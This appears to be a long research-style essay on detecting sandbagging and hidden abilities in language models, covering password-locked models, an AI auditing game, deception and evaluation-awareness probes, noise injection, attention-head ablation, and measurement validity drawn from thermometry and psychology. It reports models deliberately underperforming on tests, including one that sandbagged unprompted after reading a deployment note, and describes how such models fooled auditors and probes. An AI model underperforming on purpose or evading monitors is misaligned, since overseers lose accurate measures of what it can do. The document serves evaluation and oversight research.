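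*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a more refined measure for fine-tuning, meant to help distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. A researcher gives the model labeled examples one at a time and adds up its loss on each label before training on it. The loss is higher when the model gave the label a lower probability. She then subtracts the fully trained model's total loss on all the labels. The difference is the predictive information the model absorbed from the examples.

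The evaluator could adapt this by rebuilding her vector after each solved story. At first the model is guessing, so each label takes 1 bit to encode. Suppose that after five stories it gives the right cupboard a probability of 0.9, so each later label takes 0.15 bits. The total over 50 stories is about 11.8 bits. Encoding the same labels with the final vector would take 7.6 bits, about 4 fewer. If the improvement had come only after 40 stories, the difference would have been about 34 bits. A difference of 4 bits fits an ability that was almost ready for use, while 34 bits would suggest that the examples supplied more of it.

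Other evidence suggests that vectors are poor at adding knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on several kinds of behavior. Steered models scored 90.8 for showing a personality trait, against 87.9 for a prompted Llama model. When the models had to imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The paper attributes this to the biographical knowledge that the imitation requires. This gives an evaluator some reassurance that steering did not supply the capability if the test depends on many separate facts, but not if one simple rule can solve it.

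### Damage to general ability

A steered model may gain on the Maxi stories and lose elsewhere. Besides the settings limited to a loss of 3 percentage points on general benchmarks, Raj tested settings with limits of 1 and 5 points:

| Permitted loss | Settings selected, out of 56 | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

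With the strictest limit, Raj found no usable setting in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behavior on new questions, so most of the failures came from lost ability. Some of the failures may reflect cautious statistics, because Raj rejected a setting if the data could not rule out too large a loss of ability.

The 3-point settings also made the models worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text, raising their perplexity by 6.6 percent on average. Interventions that were stronger relative to the model's normal activations tended to harm prediction more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

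Steering fewer tokens can help. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then let the models continue unsteered. Across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more of the models' general ability. It even influenced the format of final answers after long reasoning. But the tasks concerned safety, tone and format, so they don't show whether brief steering would sustain a skill such as planning.

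General damage usually makes the steered score too low, but damage to a closely related skill would be more worrying. If the steered model answers the belief questions correctly but can no longer say where the chocolate really is, it may be naming the starting cupboard no matter what it is asked.

### Why a failed attempt shows little

If steering leaves the score at 52, the model may still have the ability. Tan and colleagues knew that their locked models could answer the science questions. In two of the password-locked models, vectors built from labels worked, but vectors built from activations recorded while the same models answered honestly failed. Someone who had tried only the second kind would have wrongly concluded that those two models lacked the knowledge. Similarly, the low steered score in the public-figure result came on a task that a prompted model did well.

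Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works at only one layer or a few, and that it had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. They couldn't tell whether such a model lacked the concept, represented it nonlinearly or needed a vector built differently.

The evaluator can give a failure more weight by first running the same procedure on a similar model whose ability to predict false beliefs has been locked. If the procedure recovers the ability in that model but not in her own, she has some evidence that her model lacks it. If it fails on the locked model too, she has learned only that her procedure doesn't work.

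## Looking for signs that a model is holding back

An evaluator who can't raise a score by steering can still check whether the model is sandbagging. If she finds signs that it is, she would know that the score is too low, but usually not by how much. Suppose two models each get 52 of the 100 Maxi stories right. The first can solve 20 but deliberately fails 8 of them, and it guesses on the other 80, getting 40 right. The second can solve 90 but deliberately fails 43 of them, and it guesses on the other 10, getting 5 right. If they stopped holding back, the first would score 60 and the second 95. To tell them apart, she would have to count the deliberate errors, which requires a detector that is accurate on single answers.

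*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means deliberately performing below a capability that may be unknown, so the paper tests for the tendency to sandbag instead. The researchers pick questions that a model answers correctly in a plain setting. They then tell the model that these questions stand in for a dangerous-capability test, that a high score would get it modified, and that it should covertly underperform. They also fine-tune it on invented documents that support this story. If the model then fails questions it previously answered correctly, it has shown a tendency to sandbag, but this doesn't show that sandbagging caused any particular low score.

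Answers alone sometimes reveal deliberate errors. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how clinical psychologists test people who may be faking a memory problem. Someone who really can't remember will get about half of the two-choice questions right, so a person who scores far below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 Maxi stories, a guessing model would get 40 or fewer right only about 3 percent of the time, so a score that low would suggest deliberate errors, but a score of 52 would not. The method also failed on small language models that the researchers told to underperform, because these models favored one answer position instead of avoiding the right answers.

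### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a contest between two teams. Taylor and colleagues report that a red team made five models by fine-tuning existing open ones. It password-locked two of them, training them to imitate a weaker model. The other three were honest, but two of these had odd, harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors.

The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. They did not know how the red team had made the models. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe and hacking exercises that involve finding a hidden piece of text. For comparison, the auditors had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be honest. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations,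 then another 80 in which they could also train the models. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every sandbagging model and at 50 percent or less for every honest one.

| Model | What it really was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
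| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, no more capable than the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The rules rewarded high confidence, which may have inflated their probabilities, but their rankings were also wrong.

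Most of the auditors' errors in the first phase came from relying on transcripts and prompts. Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model, so its transcripts did not raise suspicion. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it did. The auditors expected more from a model of that size and grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They also looked for unusually large gains from new prompts, but some honest models gained more than Cedar did.

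In the second phase, training on a single solved example raised Cedar's scores so much that the auditors changed their minds. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises and wrongly cleared Oak. When the researchers later did so, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. With that result, the auditors would have caught Oak but might have greatly overestimated how much it was holding back. The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide error rates for any method.

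### Deception probes

The auditors' best evidence in the first phase came from the models' activations. For each model, they trained linear probes to tell apart the activations it produced when told to play an honest character and those it produced when told to play a dishonest one. They hoped these probes would also give high scores to a model that was deliberately answering badly.

This worked on Cedar. At both a middle layer and the last layer, its deception scores on many tasks were high compared with ordinary chat and with the small honest model. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the scores fell when they unlocked Cedar with its password. The difference remained when they compared right answers only with right answers and wrong answers only with wrong ones, so the probes weren't just detecting errors. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, with higher deception scores when Cedar played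 well than when it blundered. A probe that behaves like this can't be used to count deliberate errors, even if its average score correctly flags the model.

The probes also gave high scores to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak to raise those scores. The auditors could see what was causing the high scores but couldn't separate it from any real sign of sandbagging. With Oak they at least avoided being misled, because they had checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag. Oak's performance fell but its deception scores didn't rise, so they discarded the probe.

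The error on Maple came from the comparison. Maple looked suspicious because its deception scores were higher on the tests than in a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues used a larger and more varied set. Choosing the conversations involves a trade-off. They should resemble the test, so that a change of subject doesn't affect the probe, but the auditors must also be sure that the model isn't deceptive in them. If a model's deception scores were high in the conversations too, its test scores would look normal.

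The auditors never trusted the probes enough to act on them. They would have made somewhat better predictions if they had, but that is easier to say now that we know which models were holding back. A probe that flags Cedar correctly and Baobab wrongly is little help to someone who doesn't know the truth about either.

After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, using transcripts in which they had told the small honest model to underperform. These probes did about as well as the deception probes. The sandbagging probes gave Cedar high scores on tic-tac-toe and the hacking exercises but not on the reasoning puzzles, where it was also sandbagging, and they missed Oak.

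Features from a sparse autoencoder were also hard to interpret. One, labeled as the assistant admitting that its information may be wrong, was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat, but its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar sandbagged on each task. The honest model from which the red team made Cedar also looked suspicious, because its most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it refused nothing.

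### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognize them, so an evaluator might look for signs of that recognition. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each combination of its 80 layers and six sets of training examples. The probe they chose for further work distinguished test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. When they applied the probe to existing deception tests, it classified 100 percent of the prompts in one test as test-like, 94 and 81 percent in two others, and 37 percent in a fourth, whose prompts were short and realistic.

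Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether changing this awareness would stop a model from sandbagging. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama got 58.6 percent right normally and 15.6 percent when told to sandbag. They then tried to recover the difference:

| Change | Share of the difference recovered | Resulting accuracy |
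|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with the best of 15 features | 25% | About 26% |
| Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model is deployed | 83% | About 51% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25 percent, and the best feature raised accuracy only to about that level. It may have disrupted the model's avoidance of right answers without getting it to use what it knows. This would also explain why a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much (22 percent), while features for accuracy and top performance did little. The original accuracy of 15.6 percent was stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the steered result because it was far below chance.

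Test-awareness probes may also detect the format of a prompt. Researchers often train them to distinguish benchmark questions from chat, and benchmark questions tend to look alike. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from test-awareness by presenting tests and real requests each in both a rigid benchmark format and a casual one, so a probe that relies on format will fail on half of the prompts.

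*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used these prompts to measure how well open models can say whether they are in a test. With ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714. With the crossed prompts, the best had 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is almost chance. When the researchers reworded a different set of questions so that models could no longer tell whether they were in a test, activation probes trained on the original wording still detected the tests with an AUC of at least 0.98.

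Nayan and colleagues checked whether six measures of test awareness rank models similarly. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated, which was identifying tests and giving stable responses to harmful requests when the framing changed. How well a model's answers identified tests was unrelated to how well a probe of its activations identified them (a rank correlation of −0.11). A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave.

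Steering gives better evidence that the information matters. Changing one layer had almost no effect in three models. Changing three layers of Llama-3.1-8B together affected both its ability to identify tests and how often it complied with harmful requests, the latter by 7.5 percentage points in either direction, while random vectors affected neither. But these are safety results. For the Maxi stories, a test-awareness probe would show only that the model had met one condition for sandbagging on tests. The evaluator could then rewrite the stories as ordinary requests, perhaps from a parent writing a children's book, and see whether the score changes.

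### Adding noise to the weights

Probes detect a particular sign of concealment. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that doesn't require knowing that sign in advance. They added random numbers to a model's weights and retested it. This should damage the tested ability in an ordinary model, but it can raise a sandbagging model's score, because the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it disrupts the ability.

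They tried 100 noise levels, from barely noticeable to strong enough to make the model incoherent, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. They then divided the best score by the score without noise to get an improvement ratio:

| Model and test | Ordinary | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
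| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked, GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratios for ordinary models are slightly above 1 because they compare the best of many noisy scores with a single normal one. A simple classifier given only this ratio was 96 percent accurate at identifying sandbagging in models it hadn't been trained on.

Mistral Large sandbagged without being told to. Its instructions were to do as well as possible, but while looking through files it found a note saying that developers would not deploy a model that did too well at arithmetic. It answered 66.6 percent of 30 problems correctly, while two of its noisy versions answered all 30 correctly. The original model often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer wrongly to stay below the limit, so an evaluator could have caught the sandbagging by reading that reasoning. The two versions with perfect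 scores didn't mention the note.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting score, so it doesn't measure how much a model is holding back. A model that starts at 52 percent can't get a ratio above 1.92 even if it reaches 100, while one that starts at 5 percent gets a ratio of 5 by reaching 25. On a small test, the best of 500 noisy versions can also score well by chance. If the evaluator's model is guessing, and its noisy versions guess independently, the best of them will get about 65 of the 100 Maxi stories right, for a ratio of 1.25, which is higher than the sandbagging Llama's. As with steering vectors, she should choose the noisy version on some plots and score it on others.

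Taylor and colleagues had less success with a related technique, called fuzzing, which they tried after the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was inconsistent and much smaller than in models told to sandbag, where they had seen a ratio of about 2. Cedar reached 1.25 on the puzzles and science questions, but noise often helped it almost as much when it was unlocked. The technique may therefore detect any ability that a test fails to bring out, whether or not the model is sandbagging. It also requires running the whole test many times, which takes a lot of compute when each task has hundreds of steps.

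*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used noise injection as a baseline for its method, again with mixed results. In models told to sandbag, noise injection raised the average score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by 29 points for Qwen3-32B and 9 for Mistral-24B, but lowered it by 1 for GPT-OSS-20B.

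### Networks of attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues' own method borrows from neuroscience, where researchers have found that connections between brain regions differ when people lie. The team gave four models the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with one that gave them a reason to answer wrongly. They recorded what each attention head produced just before the answer. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs tended to change together from one question to the next, and kept the strongest 25 percent of all possible connections.

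They then used an algorithm to group heads that had many connections with one another when the model answered other questions honestly. In Mistral-24B, the average head was connected to 7.0 percent of all other heads through links within its own group under the honest prompt, and to 5.9 percent under the sandbagging prompt. The total number of connections was the same under both prompts, so more of them ran between groups under the sandbagging prompt. The within-group percentage fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping algorithms, by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

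Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points. In two of the models, other control prompts, including ones that asked for random answers or told the model to refuse, had similarly small effects. But the 16 comparisons come from only four models, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate findings would be. None of the control prompts openly asked for wrong answers, for instance as a joke, so the change could be a sign of producing wrong answers rather than of concealing an ability.

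To see whether the affected heads mattered, Niyigaba and colleagues ablated the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. Mistral-24B's MMLU score under the sandbagging prompt rose from 24 to 53 percent, while ablating random heads left it at 22. Qwen3-32B rose from 27 to 65 percent, and ablating random heads again made no difference. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so it can't explain these gains. The ablation lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models, so it did little general damage. The researchers say their results don't establish that the change in connections causes sandbagging, and ablating these heads may help for some other reason.

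### Finding an honest condition

Niyigaba and colleagues had to compare a model's sandbagged answers with its honest ones to know which heads to ablate. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging may not have any answers that she knows are honest. If she had a prompt that made the model answer honestly, she could use its score with that prompt and wouldn't need to ablate anything.

The researchers faced this problem with password-locked models, since an evaluator wouldn't know the password. In place of the honest condition, they started the model's response with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly, which recovers part of the ability. They then tested ablating the heads they found this way in combination with either the phrase or five solved examples. Ablation added at most 1.4 points to the scores of four models trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning the selected heads on a few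 solved examples beat the better of the two combinations in only one of the four models.

A method that changes a single direction has the same requirement. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recorded activations on 40 science questions under honest and sandbagging conditions, and took the average difference v, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation vector h with

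h′ = h + (t − v·h) v,

where t is the average value along v when the model is honest. Ordinary steering adds the same amount every time, but this formula adds whatever is needed to reach the honest value. At the best layer, it closed at least 70 percent of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores in 28 of 33 models, and the median was 96 percent.

Tan and colleagues think the choice of layer matters because early layers mark the input as one to answer badly, and a later layer uses that mark to determine the answer. If researchers erase the mark too early, the model recreates it, and if they erase it too late, the answer is already fixed. The best layer was usually close to the one that changed the mark most (a correlation of 0.84). But the median recovery was only 2 percent in 15 other models, whose training had made many layers change most of the activations when the password was missing,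 so a failed attempt would not show that a model is honest.

The evaluator could look for a substitute in tasks where her model has little reason to hold back. For example, she could compare the activations from simple questions about where the chocolate is with those from the belief questions. But the two kinds of question also differ in difficulty and content, so the resulting direction might have nothing to do with sandbagging. She should test the direction on a locked model before relying on it, as she would with a steering vector.

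## Validating an internal measure when behavior cannot be trusted

Developers normally check a new test against a criterion, but the evaluator doubts the scores on the Maxi stories, which are the obvious choice. Suppose she creates a belief measure, from 0 to 100, that combines her probe's accuracy with the effects of altering Maxi's belief. If it agreed with the scores for every model, it would repeat their mistakes and be of no use to her. If it gave 80 for the model that scored 52, the comparison wouldn't show which number was wrong. She can keep the model's doubtful answers out of the probe's training by taking the labels from the stories instead, but that doesn't show that a high reading means a capable model.

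### Thermometers before anyone knew the temperature

Physicists once had to choose between thermometers before any trusted temperature existed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, compares three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
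| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody observes temperature directly. A thermometer shows another quantity, such as the height of a column of liquid, and its user needs a rule to convert that quantity into a temperature. But testing the rule would require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. An evaluator who wants to convert a probe's output into an amount of ability also needs such a rule.

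In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures by mixing freezing and boiling water. He expected equal amounts to end up halfway between the two, at 40 on a scale from 0 to 80. His mercury thermometer showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favored mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water could not establish the true midpoint until somebody settled whether that was so.

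In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, mercury thermometers made of two different kinds of glass showed 360.5 °C and 354.0 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this proved only that air behaved more consistently than its rivals, not that it gave the correct temperature. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by up to 3 degrees.

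The evaluator can begin with Regnault's test. She builds the belief measure several times, with different plots, random seeds and wordings, and checks whether the versions give similar readings for the same model. If one version gives 80 and another 35, she can reject the measure without knowing the model's true ability. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence that the measure is valid, because they may all share a flaw in the design of the stories.

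Chang's answer to the circularity is that scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which he calls epistemic iteration. NYU's notes on a later chapter give the example of Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture but knew that the vessel's own temperature affected it. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the mixture's temperature, which he didn't yet know. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that temperature and repeating the experiment, with the error shrinking each time. Similarly, a rough probe might lead an evaluator to a better prompt, and the answers to that prompt would be a better check on her next probe.

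### Construct validity

Psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence also have no trusted standard to check their tests against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume affects test performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. To establish this, researchers state how the construct relates to other things they can observe, then check whether the test scores show the same relationships.

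For example, a test of proneness to anxiety should agree with friends' ratings of how tense someone is, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher on it than other people. Scores should have little relation to career goals or social class. If they were strongly related, the test might be measuring academic ambition, which, like anxiety, could make students sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. None of these observations is the standard for judging the test, and each could be wrong.

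A test can become more trustworthy than the judgments that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists accepted the Binet intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments. Decades later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for an explanation in the child's study skills or the teachers' judgment. Researchers could come to trust the belief measure in the same way, by checking that it agrees with the answers on models and prompts where nobody has a reason to doubt them. The measure could then count as evidence against a questionable score.

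Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity, so at most 84 percent reflects creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the tentative minimum is 36 percent. The evaluator could estimate the upper limit for her belief measure by comparing it with a measure of general story comprehension, though comprehension and belief tracking are probably not independent. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed the advice to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

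When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers may revise the test or the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl require them to check the revision against new data. They also insist that researchers validate an inference rather than a test. For example, an evaluator might infer from a belief measure above 70 that the model can get 90 of 100 stories right after light fine-tuning. Evidence for that inference would not automatically support the claim that some prompt gets the model to 90.

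### Models whose ability is known

Password-locked models offer a way to check an internal measure without relying on suspect answers. They imitate a strong model when given the password and a weak one otherwise. For programming tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a weak 1-billion-parameter model without the password. They first trained the weak model to attempt the tasks, because otherwise it often produced nothing that counted as an attempt.

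Fine-tuning could recover most of the hidden ability without the password. One good example was often enough for tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, but the multiple-choice questions in MMLU took a few hundred. A multiple-choice answer contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

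The quality of the examples mattered. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the ability to write programs and to explain errors in them. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that was so bad at mathematics that there were few right answers to reward.

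These experiments tested training methods, but the evaluator can also use locked models to test her belief measure. She locks a model that can predict false beliefs and takes a reading without the password. The reading should be about as high as with the password, and well above the reading for the weak model that the locked model imitates. She also needs a sham lock, a model that can't predict false beliefs, which she trains to imitate one weak model with the password and another without it. If the sham lock also gets a high reading, her measure detects passwords rather than the ability.

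A measure can pass all these tests and still fail on a model that hides or fails to show an ability for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues name several ways locked models may differ from such a model. A locked model may follow a simple rule, such as answering badly when there is no password, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked model's strong answers are also unusually easy to bring out because the researchers specially trained it to give them. Without that training, the same ability might be harder to bring out by further training and harder to read from the activations. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage because the weak model had learned from the strong one's answers, so it produced some right answers to reward.

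How easily a lock can be removed also depends on how researchers install it. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some learned the task first and received the lock through fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group to the same extent took two to four times as much data. A lock added at the end may leave the original computation almost intact, which would also make it easy to detect with a probe. In the auditing game, probes that flagged one locked model missed the other, so the evaluator should use several kinds of lock. The unlocking experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then, so the amounts of data may not apply to current models.

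### Predicting what training will recover

The evaluator can also test her measure on natural models by predicting how training will change them. Cronbach and Meehl cite a questionnaire that Edward Strong used to match students' interests with occupations. Most of the students who scored high on interest in engineering were working as engineers 19 years later. An evaluator can check her predictions much sooner. She can take 20 models that all score about 50 on the Maxi stories, compute the belief measure for each, and write down how well she expects each to do after fine-tuning on 20 solved stories. She then trains copies of the models and tests them on new plots.

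She has to fix the training examples, the number of steps and the test stories beforehand, or she could keep training until a model reached the score she expected. She also needs a competing forecast that doesn't use the internals, such as one based on the logit margin and the model's size. If larger models learn faster, a belief measure that rises with size will look like a good predictor. The measure is useful only if it improves on the competing forecast. Truong's internal measures clearly did so only within a single training run.

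Training is an imperfect criterion. Suppose the measure gives 80, the evaluator predicts a score of 90, and the trained copy gets 54. The measure may be wrong, or the examples may have been as unhelpful as Llama-7B's were to the locked models. She can test the examples by running the same training on a locked model. A score much higher than predicted is easier to interpret. If the measure gives 10 and training on three solved stories raises the score to 90, the measure has probably missed something, unless the stories taught a shortcut such as naming the cupboard where the chocolate started.

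Successful predictions of different kinds support a measure more than many similar ones do. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a personality scale that psychologists had built from patients with antisocial personalities. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and students who later dropped out of school all scored high on it. Clinicians could have predicted these results from their idea of what the scale measured, but it is hard to think of another simple description that fits all three groups. The evaluator could likewise predict the performance of trained copies on stories about a mislabeled box, stories about a character who hears a false rumor, and tasks that require writing a story's next scene. A shortcut that works for the two cupboards will probably fail on at least one of these.

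### Following a known increase in ability

A measure that separates strong models from weak ones may still fail to distinguish a score of 60 from one of 95. Testing this requires models whose ability differs by known steps, which an evaluator could make by adapting Greenblatt and colleagues' task with the four numbers. Their strong model had learned 32 functions, and for the weak one they replaced 16 of these with a function that does nothing. The evaluator could train versions with 8, 16, 24 or 32 working functions, lock them so that they all give equally bad answers without the password, and check whether the measure ranks them correctly.

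For the Maxi stories, she could train copies of a small model on increasing numbers of stories about mistaken people, and then lock each copy. These results are invented:

| Training stories | Score with password | Score without password | Belief measure without password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 50 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 52 | 29 |
| 4,000 | 78 | 49 | 58 |
| 16,000 | 93 | 51 | 71 |

The scores without the password show no trend, while the belief measure rises with the score obtained using the password. The increases are uneven. Between the second and third rows, the score with the password rises by 15 points and the measure by 29. Between the third and fourth, the score rises by another 15, but the measure by only 13. She can draw a curve through these points to translate readings into scores, at least for models like this one. She should not assume that four times as many stories means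 four times as much ability, as De Luc assumed that equal amounts of heat meant equal steps in temperature.

The measure also should not change when something other than the ability changes. The evaluator can train another set of copies on the same amount of unrelated fiction. If their readings rise too, she is measuring how much fiction a model has read. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar warning about intelligence tests. Older children should generally do better, but a question whose results correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. A belief measure that correlated perfectly with the number of training stories, even for copies that had learned little from them, would be suspect for the same reason.

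The evaluator can also run the test in reverse, by damaging an ability and checking whether the measure falls. Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and he concluded that the mazes were the better measure of planning. Similarly, if the evaluator trains a model to lose track of who saw what, the measure of belief tracking should fall while a measure of grammar stays the same. But fine-tuning sometimes only hides an ability, as Jain and colleagues found with letter counting. If the measure doesn't fall, the evaluator has to check whether a little retraining brings the ability back before concluding that the measure is wrong.

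### Agreement between methods that fail for different reasons

Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, a temperature at which no single instrument was reliable. Pouillet compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically, and they all gave about −40 °C. Because these instruments rely on different physical effects (the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and an electric current), they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

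Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the methods could share an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that a shared bias can make measurements converge on a wrong value. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, which agreed with each other, but according to NYU's notes, each was as poorly established as his.

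*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method for estimating how often two imperfect medical tests are wrong when nobody knows which patients are ill. The method applies both tests to two groups with different rates of the disease. It requires the tests to be conditionally independent, which means that among ill people, and separately among healthy people, an error by one test does not change the chance of an error by the other.

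To apply this to capabilities, let each case be one model paired with one task. An evaluator has two groups of 1,000 cases. The model can do the task in 50 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, but she doesn't know these rates. Her first test is a probe, which detects 90 percent of capable cases (a sensitivity of 0.9) and correctly identifies 80 percent of incapable ones (a specificity of 0.8). It wrongly flags the other 20 percent because it sometimes finds information that the model can't use. Her second test is brief fine-tuning, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95. It misses more capable cases than the probe does, but it seldom teaches the model an ability it lacked.

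In the first group, both tests detect 500 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 315 of the 500 capable cases. Both are wrong about 500 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 5 of the incapable ones. That makes 320 cases in which both are positive. The other cells follow in the same way. The brackets show capable plus incapable cases, which the evaluator can't see:

| First group | Fine-tuning positive | Fine-tuning negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
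| Probe positive | 320 (315 + 5) | 230 (135 + 95) | 550 |
| Probe negative | 55 (35 + 20) | 395 (15 + 380) | 450 |
| Total | 375 | 625 | 1,000 |

| Second group | Fine-tuning positive | Fine-tuning negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe positive | 72 (63 + 9) | 198 (27 + 171) | 270 |
| Probe negative | 43 (7 + 36) | 687 (3 + 684) | 730 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

She has six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of capable cases in each group. Each table has four cells that must add up to 1,000, so it provides three independent numbers, or degrees of freedom. Two tables provide six, which is just enough. This count assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. If the error rates differed between groups, there would be ten unknowns.

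Hui and Walter find the values by maximum likelihood, which picks the ones that make the observed tables most probable. With these exact numbers, ordinary algebra gives the same result. Let p and q be the shares of capable cases in the first and second groups. For each test, let J be its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The probe is positive in 55 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second, and fine-tuning in 37.5 and 11.5 percent. These differences come only from the different shares of capable cases:

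J₁(p − q) = 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28

J₂(p − q) = 0.375 − 0.115 = 0.26

The tests are also positive together more often than they would be by chance, because both respond to the ability:

J₁J₂ p(1 − p) = 0.320 − 0.55 × 0.375 = 0.11375

J₁J₂ q(1 − q) = 0.072 − 0.27 × 0.115 = 0.04095

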